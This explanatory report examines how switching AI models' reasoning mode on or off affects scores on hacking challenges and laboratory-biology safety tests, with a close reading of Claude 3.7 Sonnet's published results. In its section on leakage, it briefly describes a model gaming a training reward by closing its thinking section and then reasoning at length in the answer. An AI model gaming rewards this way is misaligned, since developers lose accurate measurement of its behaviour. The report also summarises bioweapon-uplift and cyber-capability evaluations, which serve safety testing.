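# AI models with thinking on and off in cyber and biology evaluations

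## What are thinking modes, and what do the cyber and biology tests measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Many current models can either answer a question straight away or write out a long passage of reasoning first. Developers usually call the second way "thinking", and several offer a setting that turns it on or off. Since late 2024, developers and outside testers have published scores with and without thinking on two kinds of safety test: hacking challenges and questions about laboratory biology. Some comparisons use one model with the setting changed, and others use two related models with different weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model writes). If scores rise when a model reasons first, the question is how much of the rise the reasoning itself explains.

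### Answering directly and answering after reasoning

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write the next token, it runs all the text so far through its network once, computes a probability for every possible token, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this for every token, and each pass involves a roughly fixed amount of computation. When the model answers directly, it has to produce the first token of its answer in the first pass after the question, and for a multiple-choice question that token may be the whole answer. If the model writes a reasoning passage first, it does more computation before answering, and later passes can use the partial results and corrections in that passage.

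With thinking switched off, a model writes no reasoning before its answer, but it can still work out a good deal within the network's passes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document OpenAI published about the model's training and safety tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded half the time on competition problems rated at about 31 minutes. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at under 4 minutes. AISI said Astra's figure might be inflated if some of the problems had been in its training data.

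People could always ask an ordinary model to work step by step, but after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, a model writes long reasoning passages without being asked to. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and gives it problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. Attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward, and over many rounds the training process adjusts the model's weights to make similar reasoning more likely. OpenAI says the resulting model tries different strategies and recognises its own mistakes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with downloadable weights, lists coding, mathematics and science among the sources of training problems.

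OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and offered it alongside its existing model, GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which it offered alongside its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. Users of either company's models had to switch models to get reasoning. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model that could answer with or without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) stresses that turning on extended thinking, the company's name for the reasoning mode, gives more time to "the very same model".

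Claude 3.7 Sonnet also let developers set a thinking budget, which is a limit on the number of tokens in the reasoning passage. Anthropic found that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling of the tokens improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. The model generally stopped before it reached the limit, so two runs with the same budget can contain quite different amounts of reasoning.

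Since then, graded settings have become common. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels (low, medium and high) and no "off" setting. Developers select the level with a keyword in the model's instructions. The level's effect depends heavily on the task. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss model's score rose from 50.4% at the low level to 92.5% at the high level on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but only from 85.9% to 90.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

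Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an "adaptive" mode, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons to suit the difficulty of the task, and a separate effort setting. More effort does not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 of 60.4% at high effort and 58.3% at maximum effort.

In this report, a thinking-enabled run is one in which the model writes out its reasoning before its answer or action. In a thinking-disabled run, the tester has turned that reasoning off or, where the developer doesn't offer that option, set it to the lowest level.

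### Hacking challenges

The standard hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a type of contest people have long competed in. An organiser hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the contestant has to recover it. CTFs suit automatic testing because a program can check the flag, so no one has to grade the method.

Most collections sort the challenges into a few categories, and OpenAI used the usual ones for gpt-oss:

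- Web: break into vulnerable software over a network connection.
- Reverse engineering ("rev"): work out what a supplied program does and find its weakness.
- Binary exploitation ("pwn"): find inputs that make a running program give up the flag.
- Cryptography ("crypto"): defeat the encryption that protects the flag.
- Miscellaneous: everything else, from puzzles to advanced techniques.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first four categories, on network challenges, and on Cybench, a public collection of CTFs.

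For CTF challenges, OpenAI gave its models a Linux machine with common security tools installed, and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the output. The test set had more than 100 public challenges, which an in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. By August 2025 the company had stopped reporting the high-school level because it was too easy to be informative. The collegiate and professional challenges required chaining at least two steps of exploitation.

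A CTF score also depends on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 12 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate per attempt on every challenge would score about 72%, and one with a 20% rate would score about 93%, so a 10-point gap becomes a 21-point gap. Between stronger models, the gap shrinks. Success rates of 50% and 90% per attempt both give scores above 99.9%, so the scores no longer show the large difference in reliability.

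OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. The usual estimate averages over every way of picking 12 attempts from the 16, so a model scores 75% on a challenge if one attempt succeeds and 100% if five do. Pass@12 measures whether the model can solve a challenge, but it is a poor guide to how often the model does so. A change of thinking mode might well show up first in that success rate.

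There is still a good argument for using pass@k in hacking tests, because an attacker can often try again and the recovered flag shows which attempt worked. Someone who asks several times for help with a failed experiment gets no such signal. Anthropic distinguished between these two situations in its own work on repeated sampling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when a separate scoring model chose among the equivalent of 256 samples without seeing the correct answer.

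Cyber ranges are similar to CTFs but harder. The model has to carry out a whole operation across an emulated network, finding its own route from one machine to the next. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that none of the models it tested could complete any of its five scenarios, even with hints.

### Biology tests

The biology tests mostly measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work. In a troubleshooting question, the model is given a description of a failed procedure and has to identify the cause or the fix.

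LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a collection of multiple-choice tests of practical research skills. Safety evaluations repeatedly use four of them. In ProtocolQA, the model is given the result of a published laboratory protocol that has been altered to include an error, and must choose the fix. SeqQA tests work with DNA and protein sequences, and FigQA tests the reading of figures from scientific papers. In CloningScenarios, the model must follow a multi-step plan for assembling pieces of DNA, a routine laboratory job. In BioLP-Bench, a separate test, the model must find a planted mistake that would make a protocol fail.

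The answer format affects difficulty a lot. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions as short-answer questions, so the model no longer has a list of options to help it. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42%.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, wrote the multimodal virology troubleshooting questions, which are called multimodal because some come with an image. The current set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical virology and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question presents a laboratory scenario and between four and ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing earns very little. Human experts also find the test hard, and OpenAI cites a mean score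 of 22.1% among 36 virologists. The gpt-oss card, however, describes a set of 350 questions with an average human score of 40%, so 2025 scores on that set are not directly comparable with scores on the current one.

Models may have seen the material in published tests during training, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all. Each question introduces a realistic error and describes the failed outcome, and the model has to identify and correct the error in a short written answer. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI compares models against their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. OpenAI also has an unpublished multiple-choice set on tacit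 knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down.

### Why developers run these tests before release

Large developers have written policies that tie safeguards to capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, which is why so many of the tests concern troubleshooting. In cybersecurity, the top level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to having suitable safeguards in place before it trains or deploys a model, but Anthropic notes that the policy sets no formal threshold for cyber risk.

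The timing matters more for downloadable weights because a developer cannot recall them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated an attacker by further training versions of the larger model on biology data and CTF challenges. It concluded that even these versions stayed below the High capability threshold in both fields.

Developers therefore have a reason to look for the best score a model can reach. Drawing it out with prompts, tools and repeated attempts is called elicitation, and thinking normally stays on for this. OpenAI used the highest reasoning level when it tested those specially trained versions, and SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests of GPT-5.5 in the "xhigh" thinking mode. A run with thinking off adds little to a decision about release, which is probably why so few developers publish one.

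### Where the leading models of 2026 stand

The models that introduced thinking modes are now far behind the leading models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's scores on four biology tests with a threshold based on expert scores. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

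| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. A year later, the company thinks the test may be close to saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between models, and is considering retiring it. ProtocolQA is the exception, with Astra still below the threshold on either count. OpenAI described the 54% figure as a consensus of experts in 2025 and as the 80th percentile in 2026, so its meaning is not entirely clear. The Astra card's biology tests do not include SeqQA, CloningScenarios or BioLP-Bench.

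On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any of the experts who had taken it, according to SecureBio. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The 61% score excludes refused questions, which is a different adjustment from OpenAI's. SecureBio found recent gains on some of its biology tests and losses on others, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a slight fall on the tests that OpenAI uses for its High level. OpenAI has also begun to try other kinds of task, including one in which the model predicts whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

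Older hacking tests are now mostly too easy to measure differences among the most capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to saturating its cyber tests. By September, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set for the same reason, and it had judged GPT-6 Astra to be at the Critical level. On ExploitBench, where models must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so more thinking could not raise its score. OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of past flaws inflated this result.

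Harder tests still show differences between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real systems with no planted flaws, the model's success rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, and that it solved none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the first three levels were between 14% and 17%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have also both completed Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built, in which the testers deliberately planted no route into a company's network. The tests in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so they measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

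## What can each kind of comparison say about reasoning?

When a model scores higher after reasoning, the cause may be the reasoning itself, the training that taught the model to reason, or something unrelated that changed between the two runs. How well a comparison can separate these explanations depends mainly on how much the two runs have in common. The published comparisons on cyber and biology tests are of three kinds.

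### Three kinds of pair

In a same-weights pair, one trained model is tested twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the main example. Both runs draw on the same stored knowledge, so knowledge cannot explain a difference in score. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the switch as a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) that sets the thinking budget. Anthropic's figures suggest that the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often with thinking on, which would lower its score in that mode.

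Runs of the same model with thinking on and off can also differ in other test conditions. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, reports such runs for two large models on 171 hacking subtasks. With thinking on, each model could write up to 65,536 tokens, about twice the limit with thinking off. A higher limit lets a model finish work that a lower one would cut short, so this difference tends to exaggerate the benefit of thinking. Even so, the number of solved subtasks hardly changed between the two settings.

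DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a same-base pair, meaning that DeepSeek built both from one pretrained model (a network that has had only its initial, general training on text) and then trained them differently. The gap between them therefore combines the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of the extra training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, points out two further complications. DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1 by training it on that model's outputs, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training and the gap understates what such training adds. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so part of the gap may come from that rather than from reasoning training.

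GPT-4o and o1 are a cross-model pair, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much they share. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and thinks the later reasoning model o3 may descend from GPT-4.1 instead. GPT-4o also has at least three versions, from May, August and November 2024, so the baseline can differ between comparisons. The gap between their scores overstates the value of reasoning if o1 had better training data or other improvements unrelated to reasoning, and could understate it if GPT-4o received useful training that o1 did not.

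Researchers in other fields also distinguish between turning thinking on or off in one model and comparing separate models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test in which models classify astronomical observations, compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and three Qwen3.5 models with thinking on and off. It does not include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as an on-off pair because they are different models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, leaves OLMo 3.1 out of its on-off comparison because the Think and Instruct versions have separate weights, although they share a name.

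### Splitting a gain into two parts

Suppose a developer starts with a model whose weights are w0, and reasoning training changes them to w1. Let Y(w, mode) be the score of weights w with thinking on or off. The total gain, from the old model answering directly to the new model reasoning first, splits like this:

Y(w1, on) − Y(w0, off) = [Y(w1, off) − Y(w0, off)] + [Y(w1, on) − Y(w1, off)]

Y(w1, off) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the equation holds for any set of scores. The last bracket is the switch effect, which is how much turning thinking on changes the new model's score. The first bracket is the change in the score for direct answers, including any effect the new training had on them.

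A same-weights pair compares one model with thinking on and off, so it measures only the effect of turning thinking on. A same-base pair compares the model before reasoning training (w0) with the trained model with thinking on, which gives the combined effect of the training and the thinking. A cross-model pair also measures a combined effect, but nobody outside the company knows whether the older model is really w0. To separate the two effects, a tester needs three scores: w0, the trained model with thinking off, and the trained model with thinking on.

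In the main example, which uses invented scores, the old model scores 30, and the new model scores 38 with thinking off and 45 with thinking on. The total gain is 15 points. Turning thinking on adds 7 of those points, or 47%, and the other 8 come from better direct answers.

| Invented case | Old model, off | New model, off | New model, on | Total gain | Switch effect | Switch effect as share of total |
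|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 30 | 38 | 45 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Most of the gain reaches direct answers | 30 | 44 | 45 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| Training changes almost nothing | 30 | 30 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Direct answers get worse | 30 | 25 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 133% |

Two of these cases have a switch effect of 1 point. In one, reasoning training raised the score by 15 points, and nearly all of that gain appeared even when the model answered directly. In the other, the training barely raised the score. A tester with only the on and off scores could not distinguish these cases, so a small switch effect does not prove that reasoning training mattered little. A large switch effect can also mislead. If training lowered the direct-answer score, the switch effect can exceed the total gain, because part of it only makes up for that drop.

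The 47% also depends on the order of the calculation. A tester might approximate the fourth score, Y(w0, on), by telling the old model to work step by step. If that score is 33, thinking adds 3 points to the old model's score and 7 to the new model's. Turning thinking on before changing the weights would then attribute 3 of the 15 points, or 20%, to thinking. Both answers are arithmetically correct. They differ by 4 points that appear only when a model has both the new model's training and room to reason, and the switch effect as defined here includes all 4.

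Epoch AI has attempted a split of this kind for real models, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new one. It measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining computation the old model would have needed to match the new model's score. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on mathematics and science tests was between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI divided the gains with thinking on by the gain with thinking off, and found that reasoning training and thinking time contributed roughly equally. Because these gains are multiples, an even split of a tenfold gain means two factors of about 3.2, and neither factor necessarily accounts for half of the percentage points gained on a test.

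Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and they rest on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) gives this some support by describing the standard mode, with thinking off, as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But an upgrade can include newer data or better training in coding. Any such improvement would be counted in the first bracket and overstate the importance of reasoning training.

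Epoch AI also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Some of the gain that the calculation attributes to training may therefore have come from the new model working through problems in its ordinary answers.

### Reasoning in thinking-disabled runs

A thinking switch usually controls a marked section before the answer. Turning thinking off leaves that section empty or removes it, but the model can still write several paragraphs of working in the answer itself, which gives it the same chance to build on intermediate results. If this raises the thinking-disabled score, the measured switch effect is too small and the measured change in direct answers is too large, while the total gain stays the same.

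Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured how much reasoning survives the switch. One of their subjects was Qwen3-8B, a small hybrid model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they compared with an older model that has no thinking mode, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 2024 AIME (AIME24), they got these results:

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer | "Wait", "hmm" and similar words, all answers |
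|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote more than a third as much text as with thinking on. On one geometry problem, it left the thinking section empty, began a solution, wrote that a step was not correct and finished with the wrong answer. A second model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three sizes of Qwen3 gave on three tests with thinking off. The prompt explains some of this reasoning, at least in the published example, where the question begins with an instruction to reason step by step. Safety testers who use similar prompts should expect answers that contain reasoning even with thinking off.

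The three accuracy scores don't fit the equation, because Alibaba did not make Qwen3-8B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using them would attribute 39 of the 57 points to the switch, but the first bracket would include the effect of a new generation of pretraining as well as the effects of reasoning training and leftover reasoning.

A better-controlled experiment in the same paper started from one base model. Wang and colleagues trained one copy on direct answers only, another on reasoning only and a third on a mixture, with 80,000 examples each. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the direct-answer copy scored 53.1% and averaged 430 tokens. The mixed copy scored 77.4% with thinking off, averaging 2,971 tokens, and 86.1% with thinking on. Turning thinking on therefore added about 9 points to the mixed copy's score, but its score with thinking on was 33 points above the direct-answer copy's.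 Some of the mixed copy's advantage with thinking off may be a real improvement in direct answering. Much of it looks like the result of reasoning within the answers, which used words such as "wait" more than 64,000 times. The amount of this reasoning can vary greatly between tests. On AIME24, the mixed copy used only one such word with thinking off, and it scored 5%, compared with 29.3% with thinking on.

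Extra text does not always improve accuracy, either. The group found training methods that cut the average length of thinking-disabled answers on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 63%.

*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports a more extreme case. On AIME24, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens and scored 23.3% with thinking off, compared with 16,466 tokens and 68.0% with thinking on. The group's earlier paper reported a similar score for the same model with thinking off, but an average of 4,636 tokens, so length seems to depend heavily on the test setup. Length is therefore a poor measure of how much useful reasoning remains with thinking off.

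The follow-up also tried to separate the modes inside the network by giving each mode its own copy of the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. On a version of Qwen3-4B, this cut the length of the thinking-disabled answers from 8,665 tokens with the earlier training method to 4,101, and raised their accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Accuracy with thinking on stayed at around 60%. Less leakage therefore doesn't always mean a bigger switch effect. Here the model wrote less reasoning with thinking off, but the effect shrank because its answers in that mode had become more accurate.

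Training can also cause reasoning to leak into the answer. To save computation, some developers give a higher reward for correct answers without thinking than for correct answers with it. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can qualify for the higher reward by closing the thinking section immediately and then reasoning at length in the answer. In an early version of one such model, AutoThink, supposedly non-thinking answers on AIME24 averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for thinking ones. The paper's remedy is to penalise non-thinking answers more than twice as long as the usual final solution in a thinking answer.

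Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, asked how much of an improvement in thinking-disabled scores comes from this kind of drift. They further trained three small hybrid models with thinking off. For each original model, they computed the average difference in internal activity between the two modes, which gave a direction from "off" to "on". The further training usually moved the thinking-disabled activity along that direction. Moving it back by the same amount removed 42–79% of the accuracy gain in the nine trained versions that had both improved and drifted towards thinking.

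They also tested the reverse, pushing the original model towards thinking without training it. The two calculations differed by an average of only 2.6 accuracy points, so the order mattered much less here than in the invented example. Their tests covered only competition mathematics and models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and a developer's reasoning training differs from theirs, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for Claude or for biology questions. But the result undermines the natural reading of the first bracket as purely an improvement in direct answering.

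The most recent study, *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the form of the question strongly affects how often models reason in their visible answers. It tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking set to "off" or, for Gemini-3-Flash, to "minimal", the lowest setting it offers. A judge model found at least one step of inference in the visible text of about 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% of answers to open-ended ones. Human annotators agreed with the judge's labels 98.8% of the time.

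The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, which partly explains the last figure. When the researchers rewrote the same numerical questions in different formats for Qwen3-32B, the judge found inference in 37% of the yes/no answers, 87% of the multiple-choice answers and 90% of the open-ended ones. This gives some reason to expect more leftover reasoning on short-answer biology tests, such as TroubleshootingBench, than on multiple-choice tests, such as LAB-Bench. The size of the difference is hard to guess because none of these studies tested laboratory questions in either format.

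Forcing a model to answer directly can overstate the switch effect, whereas the ordinary "off" setting tends to understate it. Lei and colleagues told the models to answer without any reasoning. On open-ended questions, the share of answers with visible inference fell to 62%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points among the five models that can switch thinking off completely. In a stricter version, they began the answer with "The answer is" and made the model continue from there. Average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8% across four models. Some of that drop was due to the format, because models sometimes left the answer box empty or failed to close it.

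### Reasoning between tool calls

An agent has more opportunities to reason than a model answering a single question. In a hacking challenge, it can write a few sentences before each command about what the last result means and which weakness to try. It can read these notes on later turns, so it can build up a long chain of reasoning even with thinking off. It can also write a short program to do calculations that it would otherwise have to work through in words.

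Some harnesses give the model a separate place for such notes. Anthropic tested a "think" tool, which only lets the model write down a thought between other actions, on simulated customer-service tasks. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 37% of the airline tasks without the tool, and on 57% with the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. The examples may account for part of the rise. Without the examples, the tool performed about as well as extended thinking, so a comparison between extended thinking and a "non-thinking" agent with this tool would have found almost no effect from turning thinking on.

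Readers cannot always tell from a label whether an agent had such help. Anthropic's main "no extended thinking" result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, came from a harness with a planning tool in which the model could write down its thoughts. The model could therefore reason in writing even though extended thinking, as Anthropic uses the term, was off.

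A thinking-enabled run can also involve less reasoning than its name suggests. When Anthropic introduced the "think" tool in 2025, it said extended thinking happens before the model starts its response, and recommended the tool for long chains of actions in which new information keeps arriving. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent could therefore have thinking on and still do little extra reasoning after an unexpected result. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases. Long passages of thinking can also reduce the number of commands an agent can try within a fixed token or time limit.

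All of these problems make the effect of turning thinking on look smaller than the full value of reasoning to an agent. A 2-point gap between runs with thinking on and off is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning adds little when the test is a hacking challenge with dozens of turns than when it is a multiple-choice test where the model gives only a letter.

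## What did Claude 3.7 Sonnet gain from extended thinking?

The biology and hacking sections of Anthropic's February 2025 system card report only two findings about the effect of thinking. Longer thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on one of four LAB-Bench tests, but graders often saw no benefit from it on a set of questions about biological weapons. The other scores in those sections compare the model with people, fixed thresholds or an older model.

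Anthropic probably has more data on the effect of extended thinking than it published. It tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from an early snapshot with little fine-tuning to the released model, and ran each with thinking on and off "where possible". It gave its leadership the highest score any version had reached. The public system card mostly has one score per test, for the released model.

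### LAB-Bench at different thinking lengths

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic varying the length of the model's thinking on ProtocolQA, SeqQA, FigQA and CloningScenarios. Performance improved "only for ProtocolQA", in which the model has to find the fix for a faulty protocol. Anthropic showed the result in a chart but didn't discuss it in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

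Thinking may have helped on the other three tests even though the chart shows no improvement. Anthropic's chart caption refers to "different thinking lengths" without saying whether one of them was zero. If the shortest setting still allowed some reasoning, the comparison would miss any gain from that initial reasoning, which could be large. If biology scores rose with thinking tokens as the model's mathematics scores did, going from 500 to 1,000 tokens would help about as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000.

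The model may also have done no extra reasoning at the higher thinking budgets, because it generally stopped before reaching its budget. If it needed 800 tokens for a question about a DNA sequence, raising the budget from 4,000 to 32,000 would change nothing. Anthropic doesn't report the average number of tokens used at each budget, which would show whether extra reasoning failed to help or never took place.

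Lack of room for improvement is a less likely explanation, at least for FigQA. When Anthropic called LAB-Bench saturated, it meant that the tests could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that point while still getting many questions wrong. A year later, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 58.8% on FigQA with adaptive thinking at maximum effort. When Anthropic added a simple tool for cropping images, the score rose to 77.1%. Thinking was on in both runs, so the 18-point gain came from a better view of the figures.

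Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored slightly higher on all four tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the later of two models that Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On three of the tests, longer thinking didn't raise the score, so most of that improvement probably came from something else, possibly newer training data or reasoning training that also improved the model's answers after little or no thinking. This comparison is the closest the card comes to separating the effect of thinking from other changes, but it is only a rough guide because the card has no clear thinking-off score.

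### Questions about biological weapons

Anthropic also tested the model on 33 questions about specific steps in making biological weapons. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question, and compared them with answers that people with different levels of training gave in summer 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the human experts, who had PhDs in relevant fields, on 17 of the 33 questions, below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) performed similarly.

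The graders observed that thinking "often did not seem to help achieve a better answer". Because they read the answers in full, they could have noticed an improvement too small to change the mark. But the remark is only a general impression. Anthropic didn't publish separate marks for answers with and without extended thinking, or say how many answers "often" refers to. Anthropic also didn't say whether the graders knew which answers had followed extended thinking. If they did, their expectations could have influenced their judgment.

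In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 18 on the same set, one more than before, and warned that human grading made the results highly variable. A difference of one or two questions between thinking on and off would therefore have meant little. The remark is evidence against a large benefit from thinking on these questions, but a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

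### Biology tests with no thinking-off score

Anthropic published no comparison between modes for the remaining biology tests. It says it used extended thinking in all its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, together with best-of-N sampling, which picks one answer from several and can raise a score by itself. The tests it ran itself in this category were all biological. Using extended thinking in all of them is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier statement about running both modes where possible. Most likely, Anthropic ran some tests both ways during development but relied on the results with thinking on.

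| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial, outside participants | 50% ± 21% | 24% ± 9% without a model |
| Weapons planning trial, Anthropic staff | 57% ± 20% | 27% ± 9% without a model |
| Long-form virology tasks | 69.7% | Thresholds of 50% and 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and human experts |

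In the planning trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The average score with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it, below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. In May, Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.53 under an updated marking guide from Deloitte.

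Both figures measure the value of having the model at all. To measure the value of thinking, Anthropic would have needed a third group that used the same model with thinking off. Even then, a benefit of a few points would have been hard to detect, because scores varied widely among the participants who had the model.

In the long-form virology tasks, the model worked as an agent through 13 subtasks that approximate the process of acquiring a dangerous virus. It scored 69.7%. A score below 50% would have helped Anthropic rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and a score above 80% would have pointed towards needing them. The published result doesn't show how much reasoning helped. With thinking off, the model might have scored 45%, which would mean that reasoning moved it out of the range Anthropic found reassuring, or 69%, which would mean that reasoning made almost no difference.

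Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on the virology questions doesn't show whether extended thinking helped. The two models scored about the same, and the older one had no extended thinking, but they may not have been equally good at answering these questions directly. If the newer model was worse at that, thinking could have made up the difference.

### What the hacking scores leave open

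The hacking results are harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't state whether extended thinking was on. It mentions "chain-of-thought reasoning", which could mean extended thinking or ordinary notes the model wrote between commands. The published comparison is again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new).

| Challenges solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
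| Medium | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Cybench | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

Anthropic counted an easy or medium challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, or at least once in five attempts for the larger simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven of the eight web challenges, but none of the eight reverse engineering and ordinary network challenges. It succeeded in two of the three scenarios on larger networks, using a specialised harness that handled the low-level steps of each attack.

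The two extra easy challenges show why a gain between generations can't be divided into reasoning and everything else. Suppose thinking was on in the published runs. If the model would also have solved 13 with thinking off, thinking added nothing. If it would have solved 11, the same as the older model, thinking accounts for the whole gain. It could even have solved only 8 with thinking off, in which case thinking added five challenges, and three of those only brought it level with the older model.

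If thinking was instead off, the whole gain came from other changes, and the effect of extended thinking on these challenges is entirely unknown. A run with thinking on might have solved 13 again, or 18. Whether thinking was on or off, the gain of two challenges does not set an upper limit on what reasoning can do.

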